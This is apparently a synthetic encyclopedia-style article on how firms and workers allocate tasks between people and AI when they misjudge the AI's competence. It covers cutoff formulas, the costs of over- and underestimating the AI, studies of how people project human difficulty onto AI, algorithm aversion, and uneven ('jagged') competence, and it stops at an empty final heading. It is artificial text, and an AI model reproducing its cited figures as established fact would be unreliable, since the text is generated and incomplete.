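# Task Allocation Between Workers and AI When Competence Is Misperceived

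## Giving a task to a worker or to an AI, and what a wrong belief costs

Task allocation between workers and AI is the choice of whether a person does a piece of work, an AI system does it, or an AI system does it and a person checks the output. Firms make this choice when they buy a tool and redesign jobs around it. Workers make it many times a day, whenever they decide whether to give a chatbot a draft, a calculation or a customer's question. A good choice depends on the AI's competence, meaning the probability that its output on a given task meets the required standard. People can't observe this probability directly, so they act on a belief about it. They can overestimate or underestimate it, often because they assume the AI will do as well on one task as they saw it do on another.

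A worker can do a task alone, the AI can do it with a person checking the result, or the AI can do it alone and its output is used unchecked. Checking takes effort, and the person must redo the work where they find an error. Delegation covers both cases in which the AI does the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a theory of how firms reorganise production around AI, gives the example of a data scientist with five steps to finish. The data scientist defines the business question and presents the findings. In between, the AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and drafts a report, and the data scientist reads only the report. So the AI fetches and analyses alone, while the draft is AI work with checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of worker behaviour with the same three options.

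Several parties have a stake in whether a worker or an AI does a task. The worker does the task or checks it, and often decides on the spot whether to use the AI. The manager sets the rules for its use. The firm pays the wages and the fee for the tool, and it suffers when bad work goes out. Customers receive the work, errors included, and the AI vendor has an interest in how competent the system looks. The person who chooses may therefore bear only part of the cost of a mistake. For now, suppose that a single decision-maker bears all the costs: the worker's time, the AI's running cost and the error cost, which is the loss that a wrong output causes to anyone.

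An AI's competence varies by task, so a single figure for the whole system is an average. An AI that gets 85% of a firm's work right might get 99% of invoice entries right and 60% of disputed refunds. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from the work of professionals in 44 occupations and examined whether AI under human oversight could do such tasks faster and more cheaply than unaided experts. A good overall result on that benchmark is an average over its tasks, and a manager deciding who should handle disputed refunds needs the figure for disputed refunds.

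### Where the question comes from

Economists reached the question through task-based models of automation, which assign each task in production to whichever input has the comparative advantage in it: a low-skilled worker, a high-skilled worker or a machine. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides for a course at MIT, orders tasks along a line, with cutoffs separating one group's work from the next. Firms in the standard models know how productive everyone is, so they don't misallocate tasks by mistake. Economic theories of delegation add a decision-maker who has to rely on somebody else. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study a principal who gives authority over a decision either to a person or to an AI. The AI's choices fit the principal's aims better, but a person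 with authority has a reason to put effort into learning what the options are worth. A principal who wants that effort is more likely to give the person authority and invests less in making the AI reliable.

Psychologists and engineers had encountered the problem earlier, in cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse, relying on automation too much, from disuse, relying on it too little. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating functions without regard for the effect on human performance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and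 so undercut the benefit of installing them. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the value of the automated or manual option among the causes of both errors. Misuse in this sense is close to over-delegation, which means giving the AI a task that the firm would have done better to leave to a person or to check more carefully.

### The cutoff rule

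Let the worker cost *C* per task and be right with probability *w*. Let the AI cost *c* to run and be right with probability *p*, and let an error cost *L*. Work by the AI alone then costs *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and work by the worker alone costs *C* + (1 − *w*) × *L*. The AI should get the task when its total is the smaller one, which happens when

*p* > *w* − (*C* − *c*) / *L*

The right-hand side is the cutoff. It equals the worker's competence minus the ratio of the money saved per task to the error cost. An AI that is worse at the task than the worker can therefore still be the better choice if it is cheap and errors do not cost too much.

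A firm can give a task to a worker who costs $30 and is right 95% of the time, or to an AI that costs $2. An error costs the firm $200. The worker's errors add an average of 0.05 × $200 = $10 per task, for a total of $40. The AI's total is $2 plus $200 times its chance of error, which is below $40 when that chance is under 0.19. So the AI should get the task when its competence, or chance of being right, exceeds 0.81. At a competence of 0.90, the AI costs $22 in total and saves the firm $18. At 0.70, it costs $62, which is $22 more than the worker.

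The cutoff rises towards the worker's competence as errors become more expensive. It is 0.39 when an error costs $50 and 0.936 when an error costs $2,000. At $2,000, the $28 saving justifies using the AI only if it is almost as competent as the worker. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) uses the same kind of rule: a user hands over a task only if the AI's expected error on that task is below a fixed tolerance. The user gets the full benefit of this rule only by knowing the expected error on each task.

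Checking adds a middle option. Suppose that a check takes $10 of the worker's time, catches three errors in four and never raises a false alarm, and that the worker redoes each faulty task at the usual $40. AI work with checking then costs $12 plus $80 times the chance of error. That makes it the cheapest choice for competences between 0.65 and about 0.92. Below 0.65 the worker should do the task alone, and above 0.92 errors are so rare that the check costs more than it saves. (How hard to check is a choice too, and a mistaken belief distorts it; here the effort stays fixed.)

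In this calculation, an improving AI eventually takes over the work entirely. Theorists disagree about whether that holds in real collaboration. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that there is always a level of capability beyond which the AI alone outperforms both the unaided person and the person with AI, because people treat the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlap, and so combine them badly. If the overlap is severe, the AI reaches that level as soon as it surpasses the person. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) likewise recommends withholding a weak AI's signal, showing the signal of a moderately capable one, and automating once the AI is strong.

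Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, reach the opposite conclusion. Full automation requires somebody to decide in advance which opportunities to pursue and what to do with a result, while a person adapts these judgements to the case. A better tool therefore makes the person more productive and automation harder to justify. The conclusions differ because in their model the better tool raises the payoff of the person using it and leaves the automated system unchanged, whereas in the Bayesian model a single AI improves in both roles. A firm that buys one AI model and can use it either way is closer to the Bayesian case, at least for tasks where somebody can write the rules down.

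The cutoff also treats each task separately. Demirer and colleagues show that when an AI does several steps in a row and a person checks only the last, it can be right to give the AI a step that a person would do more cheaply in isolation, because using the person would add another checkpoint. The AI then has to get every step right. If errors are independent, an AI with a competence of 0.95 on each of three steps completes the chain 86% of the time, while one with a competence of 0.90 completes it 73% of the time. Believing that competence is 0.95 per step when it is 0.90 therefore overstates the chance of completing the chain by 0.13.

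### What a wrong belief costs

Suppose the decision-maker follows the rule but believes the AI's competence is 0.1 higher than it is on every task. A task with a true competence of 0.95 still goes to the AI, and one with 0.55, believed to be 0.65, still goes to the worker, both correctly. The mistake changes the decision only where true competence is between 0.71 and 0.81, where the AI gets tasks that should go to the worker. This costs almost nothing near 0.81, because both options cost the same at the cutoff, and $20 near 0.71. The average over the band is $10.

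The total loss depends on how many tasks fall in the band. If the firm's tasks are spread evenly over true competences from 0.5 to 1, one task in five is in the band, and the overestimate of 0.1 costs an average of $2 per task across all the firm's work. An overestimate of 0.2 costs $8 per task, because the band is twice as wide and the average loss inside it is twice as large. The loss therefore grows with the square of the overestimate.

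| Error cost | Belief about the AI | True competence of misplaced tasks | Share of all tasks | Average loss per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.1 too high | 0.71 to 0.81 | 20% | $2.00 |
| $200 | 0.2 too high | 0.61 to 0.81 | 40% | $8.00 |
| $200 | 0.1 too low | 0.81 to 0.91 | 20% | $2.00 |
| $200 | 0.2 too low | 0.81 to 1 | 38% | $7.22 |
| $2,000 | 0.1 too high | 0.836 to 0.936 | 20% | $20.00 |
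| $2,000 | 0.1 too low | 0.936 to 1 | 13% | $8.19 |

Small mistakes cost the same in either direction, but a large overestimate of the AI can cost more than a large underestimate. A firm that underestimates the AI by 0.2 gives it no tasks and forgoes the $7.22 per task that correct use would have saved, which is the most it can lose by underestimating. At an overestimate of 0.19, losses on misplaced tasks cancel the entire gain from having the AI, and beyond that the firm would be better off without it.

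When errors are expensive, a much smaller overestimate cancels the savings from using the AI. With an error cost of $2,000, few tasks clear the cutoff of 0.936, and correct use of the AI saves only $8.19 per task. An overestimate of 0.1 costs $20 per task, which leaves the firm almost $12 per task worse off than if it had never bought the tool. The same overestimate costs only $2 when errors are cheap.

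The even spread of tasks is a simplifying assumption, and real firms will differ from it. If all of a firm's tasks had competences between 0.70 and 0.80, the 0.1 overestimate at $200 an error would cost about $10 per task. If none lay between 0.6 and 0.9, it would cost nothing. An overestimate can still cost money when the firm has the option of checking the AI's work. With the $10 check described above, some tasks move from the worker to the checked AI and others from the checked AI to the AI alone. The losses from these two moves, $0.80 and $1.20, again total $2.

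Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that accuracy was similarly flat around the best policy in their data. In their online experiment, people classified statements as true or false, with or without a probability estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The economists searched for the best way to split cases between people and AI, and found that tailoring the split to differences between participants barely improved predicted accuracy. They attribute this to small departures from an optimum having only second-order effects, of which the squared loss is one example.

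In the experiments in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were much more likely to hand a decision to the AI when they believed more firmly that it would be right. The link was strongest for grammar questions and weakest for questions about images, where most people already delegated.

The square also assumes that the decision-maker bears the whole loss. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker decides and the firm bears the result. When the worker is indifferent between doing the task and delegating it, the firm may strongly prefer one of the two, so a tiny change in the worker's belief can cause the firm a sizeable loss. Huang and colleagues set the AI's true competence at 0.65 and had workers believe it was 0.70 or 0.60. The overestimate enlarged the group of workers whose output AI made less valuable to the firm. The underestimate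 shrank both that group and the group whose output AI made more valuable. Underestimating the AI can only do harm under the simple rule, but it offsets some of the excess delegation when workers have private reasons to delegate too much.

### Errors of level and errors of ranking

A manager's beliefs about the AI's competence can be wrong about its level or about how the tasks rank. A belief that is 0.1 too high on every task still ranks the tasks correctly, from those the AI does best to those it does worst. If the AI's true competence is 0.90 on one task and 0.65 on another, and an error costs $200, the AI should do the first task and the worker the second, at a combined cost of $62. A manager who adds 0.1 to both figures still allocates the tasks correctly. A manager who swaps the two figures gives the AI the second task and the worker the first, and pays $112, even though this manager's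 average belief, 0.775, is correct.

Moving the cutoff does not fix the swap. A more cautious manager leaves both tasks to the worker and pays $80, and a bolder one gives both to the AI and pays $94. A level error is easier to fix, because someone can measure how far off the beliefs are overall and shift them. Agarwal and colleagues point out that anyone with a record of an AI's probability estimates and the correct answers can calibrate the estimates, which means rescaling them until a stated 70% is right 70% of the time. Rescaling does not improve how well the estimates separate good cases from bad ones.

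Their results suggest how much a good ranking can help. People working without AI classified 68.9% of the statements correctly, and people who saw the AI's estimate classified 72.3% correctly. The AI alone would have reached about 73.3%. The best policy let the AI decide the cases where its estimate was close to 0 or 1 and left the uncertain ones to people. It reached 74.9%, or 74.7% if those people did not see the AI's estimate, so nearly all of the gain came from sorting the cases. The gain may not last. They estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, in place of GPT-4o, the best policy would still send a smaller but substantial share of cases to people but would be hardly more accurate than the AI alone.

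*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* makes the same division, calling the two parts reliance loss and discrimination loss. Reliance loss comes from trusting the AI too much or too little overall. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell when the AI's answer deserves more weight than one's own. In that model, people fail to tell because they ignore how much their information overlaps with the AI's.

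Staff will usually make both kinds of error. If they rate the AI 0.1 too high on a random half of the tasks and 0.1 too low on the other half, their ratings are right on average, but the misplaced tasks still cost the firm an average of $2 per task across all its work, the same as the uniform overestimate does. A survey showing that employees rate the AI about right overall is therefore weak evidence that tasks are assigned correctly.

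### The belief about the worker

The cutoff also depends on the worker's competence, and a wrong belief about that costs just as much. If the worker in the example is right only 85% of the time but the manager assumes 95%, the correct cutoff is 0.71, the manager uses 0.81, and the loss is again $2 per task. The allocation depends on the gap between the two beliefs, so a manager who overrates both the worker and the AI by 0.1 allocates every task correctly.

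The central idea of *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, is that people use an aid when they perceive it as more reliable than themselves. In one set of experiments, students and a computer routine judged whether a soldier was present in some 200 slides of terrain, which the students saw for about three quarters of a second each. The students then chose whether their own answers or the routine's would determine a small reward. Of those who had learned that the routine had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. Misjudgement explains only part of this, since these students had seen the scores. In one of the experiments, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves, while others felt that a reward ought to depend on their own performance.

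Agarwal and colleagues used their fact-checking data to separate participants' beliefs about the AI from their beliefs about their own information. Participants made too little use of the AI's estimates, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information; they gave the AI roughly the weight it deserved. This finding assumes that all participants combine evidence by the same rule, and earlier work from 2023, also led by Agarwal, attributed the underuse to distrust of the AI instead. If the newer result holds in workplaces, a firm whose staff ignore a good tool may increase its use more by showing them their own error rates than by praising the tool.

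## How people judge what an AI can do

People often judge an AI's competence on one task by what they have seen it do on others. This works well with human colleagues, because someone who can solve hard problems in a subject can usually solve the easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, where it often misleads them. They call this human projection, the assumption that whatever makes a task hard for a person also makes it hard for the AI.

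### Projecting human difficulty

The model in *Human Learning about AI* borrows from the theory that test designers use to score school exams. Each agent has one level of ability, each task has one level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. A success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. Projection enters through the difficulty that people assign to a task when the AI does it:

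perceived difficulty for the AI = *λ* × difficulty for people + (1 − *λ*) × true difficulty for the AI

The weight *λ* runs from 0, where people see the AI's true difficulty, to 1, where they simply substitute their own.

A made-up example shows how much a single failure can count. A manager thinks a new AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong AI would get 99% of easy tasks and 60% of hard tasks right, and a weak AI would get 90% and 20% right. The manager therefore initially gives the AI a 40% chance of getting a hard task right, and then sees one result.

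| What the manager sees | Belief that the AI is strong | Expected competence on another hard task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure on an easy task | 9% | 24% |
| Failure on a hard task | 33% | 33% |
| Success on an easy task | 52% | 41% |
| Success on a hard task | 75% | 50% |

All four inferences are correct when made about a person who fits the model. But if the AI's failures are unrelated to how hard tasks are for people, a failure on an easy task is no more informative about the AI than a failure on a hard one, and the manager who lowers their estimate from 40% to 24% has overreacted.

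Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not match their difficulty for AI, and found them in school mathematics. They took 414 multiple-choice questions from TIMSS, an international test for pupils from fourth grade to high school, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They then gave every question to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 in August 2023. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Its error rate was almost the same across the range of difficulty, at about one in five for both the hardest questions and the easiest ones, which few people got wrong.

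Next, 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers and 222 others predicted those of a randomly chosen test-taker. Each person first tried to solve ten questions, then stated the chance that ChatGPT or the test-taker had answered each one correctly, and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

| | Easiest questions | Hardest questions | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief about ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% | 80% |
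| ChatGPT's actual competence | about 80% | about 80% | 82% |
| Belief about a random person | about 85% | about 30% | 64% |

On average, these people estimated ChatGPT's performance nearly correctly, but they misjudged how it ranked across questions, overestimating it by about 10 points on the easiest and underestimating it by about 15 on the hardest.

People's predictions of ChatGPT's performance fell by about 0.32 points for each extra point of human difficulty, half as steeply as their predictions for a person. People may project human difficulty onto ChatGPT only halfway, or, as Dreyfuss and Raux suggest, they may project it almost fully but think machines are better at mathematics than most humans. Consistent with their explanation, the slope for ChatGPT was nearly the same as the slope among the most optimistic tenth of people predicting a human's performance (0.32 and 0.35).

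In the second part of the experiment, people gave their belief about a hard question, saw how the agent had done on a different question, and gave their belief again. A success raised their belief in ChatGPT more when the question they had seen was hard for humans, and a failure lowered it more when the question was easy. The estimated slopes imply that a success on one of the hardest questions raised belief about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the gap between easy and hard questions was only about 5 points, partly because the hard questions ChatGPT had failed were a little less hard than those it had answered correctly.

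It's debatable how unreasonable these judgments are. For someone who knows nothing about how a language model works, human difficulty is the most obvious guide to what it can do. Dreyfuss and Raux treat projection as something people fall back on when they have little information, not as a simple bias. The sizes of the errors are also specific to 2023. Frontier models no longer have trouble with school mathematics, so someone who still expected them to do worse on the hardest TIMSS questions would now underestimate them by more. Projection can mislead people about any model whose failures don't follow human difficulty, though the tasks where this happens will change.

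### What projection does to delegation

Dreyfuss and Raux extended the model to a firm that sees many results. The firm has tasks that people find easy and tasks that they find hard, and it can give either kind to its workers or to an AI. It knows how able its workers are and learns about the AI from the tasks it hands over. Suppose it hands over only the hard tasks and the AI does better than the workers. A firm that projects completely concludes that the AI has more ability and so must also be better at the easy tasks, and it hands those over too. If the AI does worse than the workers, the firm takes everything back. It never settles on giving the AI only one kind of task, even when that would be most profitable.

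The experiment testing this used two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder set, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or to the AI, and saw after each one whether their pick had succeeded. They then chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. Assigning the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI was the best choice, with an expected 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2 and giving everything to people yields 10.1, so in this set-up relying entirely on the AI lost far fewer correct answers than not using it at all.

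Half the participants worked with an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half worked with a "black box" that the instructions described without reference to a person. Dreyfuss and Raux assumed that the neutral presentation would weaken projection. Of the participants who worked with Morgan, 34% gave it both kinds of problem and 55% chose the best split. Of those who worked with the black box, 15% gave it both kinds and 73% chose the best split.

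These percentages come from only 117 people, in a second run of the experiment. In the study's registration, *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, Raux (2024) planned for 300 to 320 participants and predicted that the neutral version would reduce full adoption and, less strongly, increase use of the best split. Only the first prediction held in the first sample of 309 people. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many participants had misjudged which set was harder for humans, since nobody had asked them to solve the problems. They ran the experiment again with the sets labelled "grade school" and "high school", and found both effects. The evidence on over-adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence on the best split. The neutral presentation also made people less optimistic about the AI from the start, but controlling for that hardly changed the effect on full adoption. More than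 half of those who worked with Morgan still found the right split after 60 results, so real people project less rigidly than the firm in the model.

The third experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that answers questions about pregnancy and children. Dewey sometimes misreads a question and answers a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of these failures from actual conversations. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing in different words, and parents rated the two answers equally useless but one mistake much more understandable than the other. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where in the car to install the seat is useless but understandable. Advice on baby food brands is just as useless, and no person would have misunderstood the question that way.

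In the experiment, 451 current or expecting parents saw the understandable failures and 454 others saw the strange ones. Belief in the chatbot fell 80% further after the strange failures, and trust fell 75% further. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or a link to parenting articles, and 49% of the first group chose Dewey, against 39% of the second. Only 3.3% and 1.3% went on to use it, roughly 15 people against 6, so the difference in actual use is shaky, while the difference in link choices is much firmer. Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so the people put off by the strange errors were turning down a good tool. The experiment showed participants only failures, so ordinary users would see such errors less often.

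### The human generalization function

Most work, unlike school mathematics, has no natural scale of difficulty. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across different subjects. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people move from one observed answer to beliefs about other questions. They collected 18,972 examples of it, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law and economics to logic puzzles. In each example, a person estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and then kept or revised the estimate.

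For most randomly drawn pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one did not change how well people expected it to do on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, doesn't affect what people expect in arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore focused the survey on pairs that were likely to change people's beliefs, and trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the AI's earlier answer was correct. By BERT's estimates, people revise their beliefs 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. A right answer to a basic question about colour does little to raise people's expectations of an AI in chemistry, but a wrong answer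 lowers them somewhat.

People's expectations then determine what they use a model for, so a better model can produce worse results. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that knows only arithmetic and another that knows arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees that the first is limited to arithmetic uses it only for that and gets no errors. A user who sees the second do some calculus may trust it with all mathematics, and it then gets a third of the topics wrong. The second model is at least as good on every question, but people don't expect the gap in its knowledge.

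To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them. Write *b* for a person's belief that the model will get a question right, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The weight *α* states how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. The score is the average of

*y* × *b* + *α* × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

divided by the average of *y* + *α* × (1 − *y*), so that it lies between 0 and 1. A user with weight *α* hands over a question when *b* is at least *α* / (1 + *α*), which is a cutoff like the one in the previous section. At *α* = 1 the cutoff is 50%, and at *α* = 99 it is 99%.

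With a cutoff of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a small model with 7 billion parameters, scored lowest, at 0.466. With a cutoff of 99%, Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392, and GPT-4 lowest, at 0.379. When errors have serious consequences, people need to doubt a model on the questions it will get wrong, and they had less reason to doubt the larger models. For example, Llama-2 70B, the largest open model in the comparison, correctly answered a question about who was playing where in a football match. People then became more confident that it would get a nearly identical question right, but it got that one wrong.

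The finding is narrow because, at a cutoff of 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model's wrong answers. GPT-4's 0.379 means that people put about 62% confidence in its wrong answers, against about 61% for Alpaca. Because of the division in the formula, a model gets hardly any credit for making fewer mistakes. If one model failed 40 questions in 100 and another failed 15, and people put about 60% confidence in the wrong answers of both, the score would rate them about equally, even though the second would do far less damage. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% cutoff is also small for an estimate from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Nobody in the study delegated anything, and the beliefs in the formula are BERT's estimates of what people would think.

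The ranking is out of date in any case, since all eight models are from 2023 or earlier. But a reliable model probably still gives people few chances to learn where it fails. Someone who asks five questions of a model that is right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of seeing no errors, compared with 17% for a model that is right 70% of the time.

### Misjudging oneself

Delegation also depends on people's beliefs about their own answers, which can be just as inaccurate. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022), people and an AI classified images, and the AI was better on average. When the AI delegated its low-confidence images to people, the combined result was better than the AI's alone, even when those people were not very good at the task. When people delegated to the AI, they gained nothing. They could not tell which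 of their own answers were likely to be wrong, although they were not averse to the AI and tried to follow a sensible strategy.

Suppose a person is right on 70% of images and an AI is right on 80%, with unrelated errors. If the person knew exactly which 30% they would get wrong and passed those to the AI, the pair would get 94% right. If the person passed on a random 30%, the pair would get 73% right, worse than the AI alone. Real people are somewhere in between, and in this experiment they were too close to the lower end for delegation to be worthwhile.

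Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, separated ability from calibration, which is how well people's confidence in their answers matches how often they are right. AI helped people of low ability more than people of high ability. Among people of equal ability, it helped the well-calibrated more. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. For example, a person who is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 85% of the time will reject a tool that is right 75% of the time. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI would narrow differences in performance nearly twice as much as it does now if everyone judged their own ability correctly.

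People also misjudge the work they produce with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than the general test-taking population but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. The comparison with the general population is rough because the study had no randomly assigned group working without AI, but the overestimate doesn't depend on that comparison. Developers have similarly misjudged how much time AI saves them.

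People who overrate their AI-assisted work have little reason to check it, and may not notice that they are overrating the AI. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, people who overrated their own information used the AI too little. Overconfidence can therefore lead people to delegate too little when they overrate the work they do alone, or too much when they credit themselves with work the AI did.

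### Do people generally overestimate AI?

The experiments so far suggest that people don't always overestimate AI. Participants' predictions of ChatGPT's mathematics performance were 2 points too low on average, and parents who saw Dewey's stranger mistakes gave up on a useful chatbot. Older research also shows people rejecting good algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between forecasts from a statistical model and forecasts from a person, for example about how well applicants to a business school would do there. The model's forecasts were better, but people who had seen it forecast, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. Algorithm aversion in this sense means losing too much confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

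*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite. People gave advice on a numerical estimate more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it than when they thought people had. The effect weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did. Participants in this study mostly had not seen the algorithm fail, whereas those in *Algorithm Aversion* had, which may account for much of the disagreement. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection accounts for some of it too, since a strange error would make people too pessimistic about an algorithm and an impressive success too optimistic.

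Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flying task, some of them with an aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong advice even when their other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Some may have overestimated the aid's reliability, while others may have just saved themselves the trouble of looking. Both groups would make the same errors, but only the first has a wrong belief that better information could correct.

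People who agree about what AI can do now may still disagree widely about what it will be able to do later. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of US adults with those of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Respondents estimated when AI could do each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level discovery, as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any firm would use it for that (Park, 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the survey). The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expect it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think that by then AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

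If the public greatly overestimated today's AI, one would expect Anthropic's staff to give lower answers than the public, and they didn't. This is decent evidence against a large and general overestimate, but both groups could be wrong in the same way, and the staff, who know the technology well, also have reasons to think highly of it. The 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people choose to join, which leaves out everyone who isn't online, and the 1,334 staff answered an internal poll. Only the public could answer "don't know", which 12% to 21% did depending on the question, and the analysis dropped those answers. A survey about eight broad tasks also can't reveal errors about particular tasks, like those that people made about ChatGPT's mathematics.

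Another problem with surveys of users is that each person answers about a different job. IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026) is a Chinese news report on a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. According to its headline, about half of them think AI can do half or more of their work, but the report's figures don't support that. In the report, 33% put the share at 30% to 60%, 14% put it at 60% to 90%, and 4% said Claude could do all of it. So 51% put it at 30% or more, and the proportion who put it at half or more could be anywhere from 18% to 51%.

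Anthropic began surveying people about work in April 2026, and its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) includes the first results. People said AI could do a larger share of their tasks than Anthropic saw people in those occupations using it for. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that people overestimate AI, because heavy users were more likely to answer the survey, and not everyone in an occupation does every task in it. People can also be right that AI could do a task and still prefer to do it themselves.

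## Why average scores mislead when competence is uneven

An AI's average score can mislead a manager even when the score is exact, because the AI's competence varies from task to task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, analyzes the resulting losses. Researchers in this area usually call uneven competence "jagged", and Gans traces the idea to an experiment in which AI helped consultants with some tasks but made their work worse on another that looked similar.

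### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans places every task at a position *x* on a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task has one correct answer, a number *Y*(*x*). The answers follow a Brownian motion, which means that the answers to two tasks a distance *d* apart differ by a normally distributed random amount with mean 0 and variance *d*. Neighbouring tasks therefore have similar answers, and distant ones may have very different answers.

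The AI knows the correct answer at some points on the line. These points lie at random, with *λ* of them per unit of length on average, so the average gap between neighbouring points is 1/*λ*. (This *λ* is unrelated to the projection weight in the previous section.) For a task inside a gap, the AI interpolates: it draws a straight line between the known answers on either side and reads off the value at *x*. No other guess has a smaller expected squared error. If the gap has length *X* and the task lies a fraction *t* of the way across, that expected squared error is

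*v* = *X* × *t* × (1 − *t*)

The error is zero at both ends of the gap and largest in the middle, where it equals *X*/4. Its average over the gap is *X*/6.

To turn *v* into competence, someone has to set a standard. Suppose an answer is good enough if it is within 1 of the truth. The AI then meets the standard 95% of the time in the middle of a gap of length 1, where *v* is 0.25, but only 52% of the time in the middle of a gap of length 8, where *v* is 2.

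### Why users meet more errors than the average gap suggests

Gans uses the example of a bridge whose pylons stand for the known points. Its spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. A person crossing it spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who will accept an average of at most 6 metres should therefore stay off the bridge, but would cross it if they relied on an engineer's average of 5 metres.

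Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap because long gaps take up more of the line. The average length of the gap a task falls into is the average of *X*² divided by the average of *X*, which for the bridge is 34 / 5 = 6.8. When known points lie at random, gap lengths follow an exponential distribution with average 1/*λ*, and the average of *X*² is 2/*λ*². Dividing the second by the first gives 2/*λ*, twice the average gap. Since the average error in a gap is a sixth of its length, the average error users encounter is 1/(3*λ*), twice the 1/(6*λ*) calculated from the average gap.

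A benchmark has the same flaw if it gives every area equal weight, regardless of how much of a firm's work falls in each. Gans's examples include GLUE, an early test of language understanding that averages the scores on its component tasks in roughly this way. Equal weighting also gives developers poor guidance. Suppose a builder can add one pylon to a stretch of the bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres. Splitting the long span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, while splitting the short one leaves 1, 1 and 8. The plain average is 3.3 metres either way. The walker's average, which weights each span by its length, falls to 3.6 metres if the long span is split but only to 6.6 if the short one is. A developer whose reputation depends on the plain average has no reason to choose the better repair.

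### The adoption cutoff

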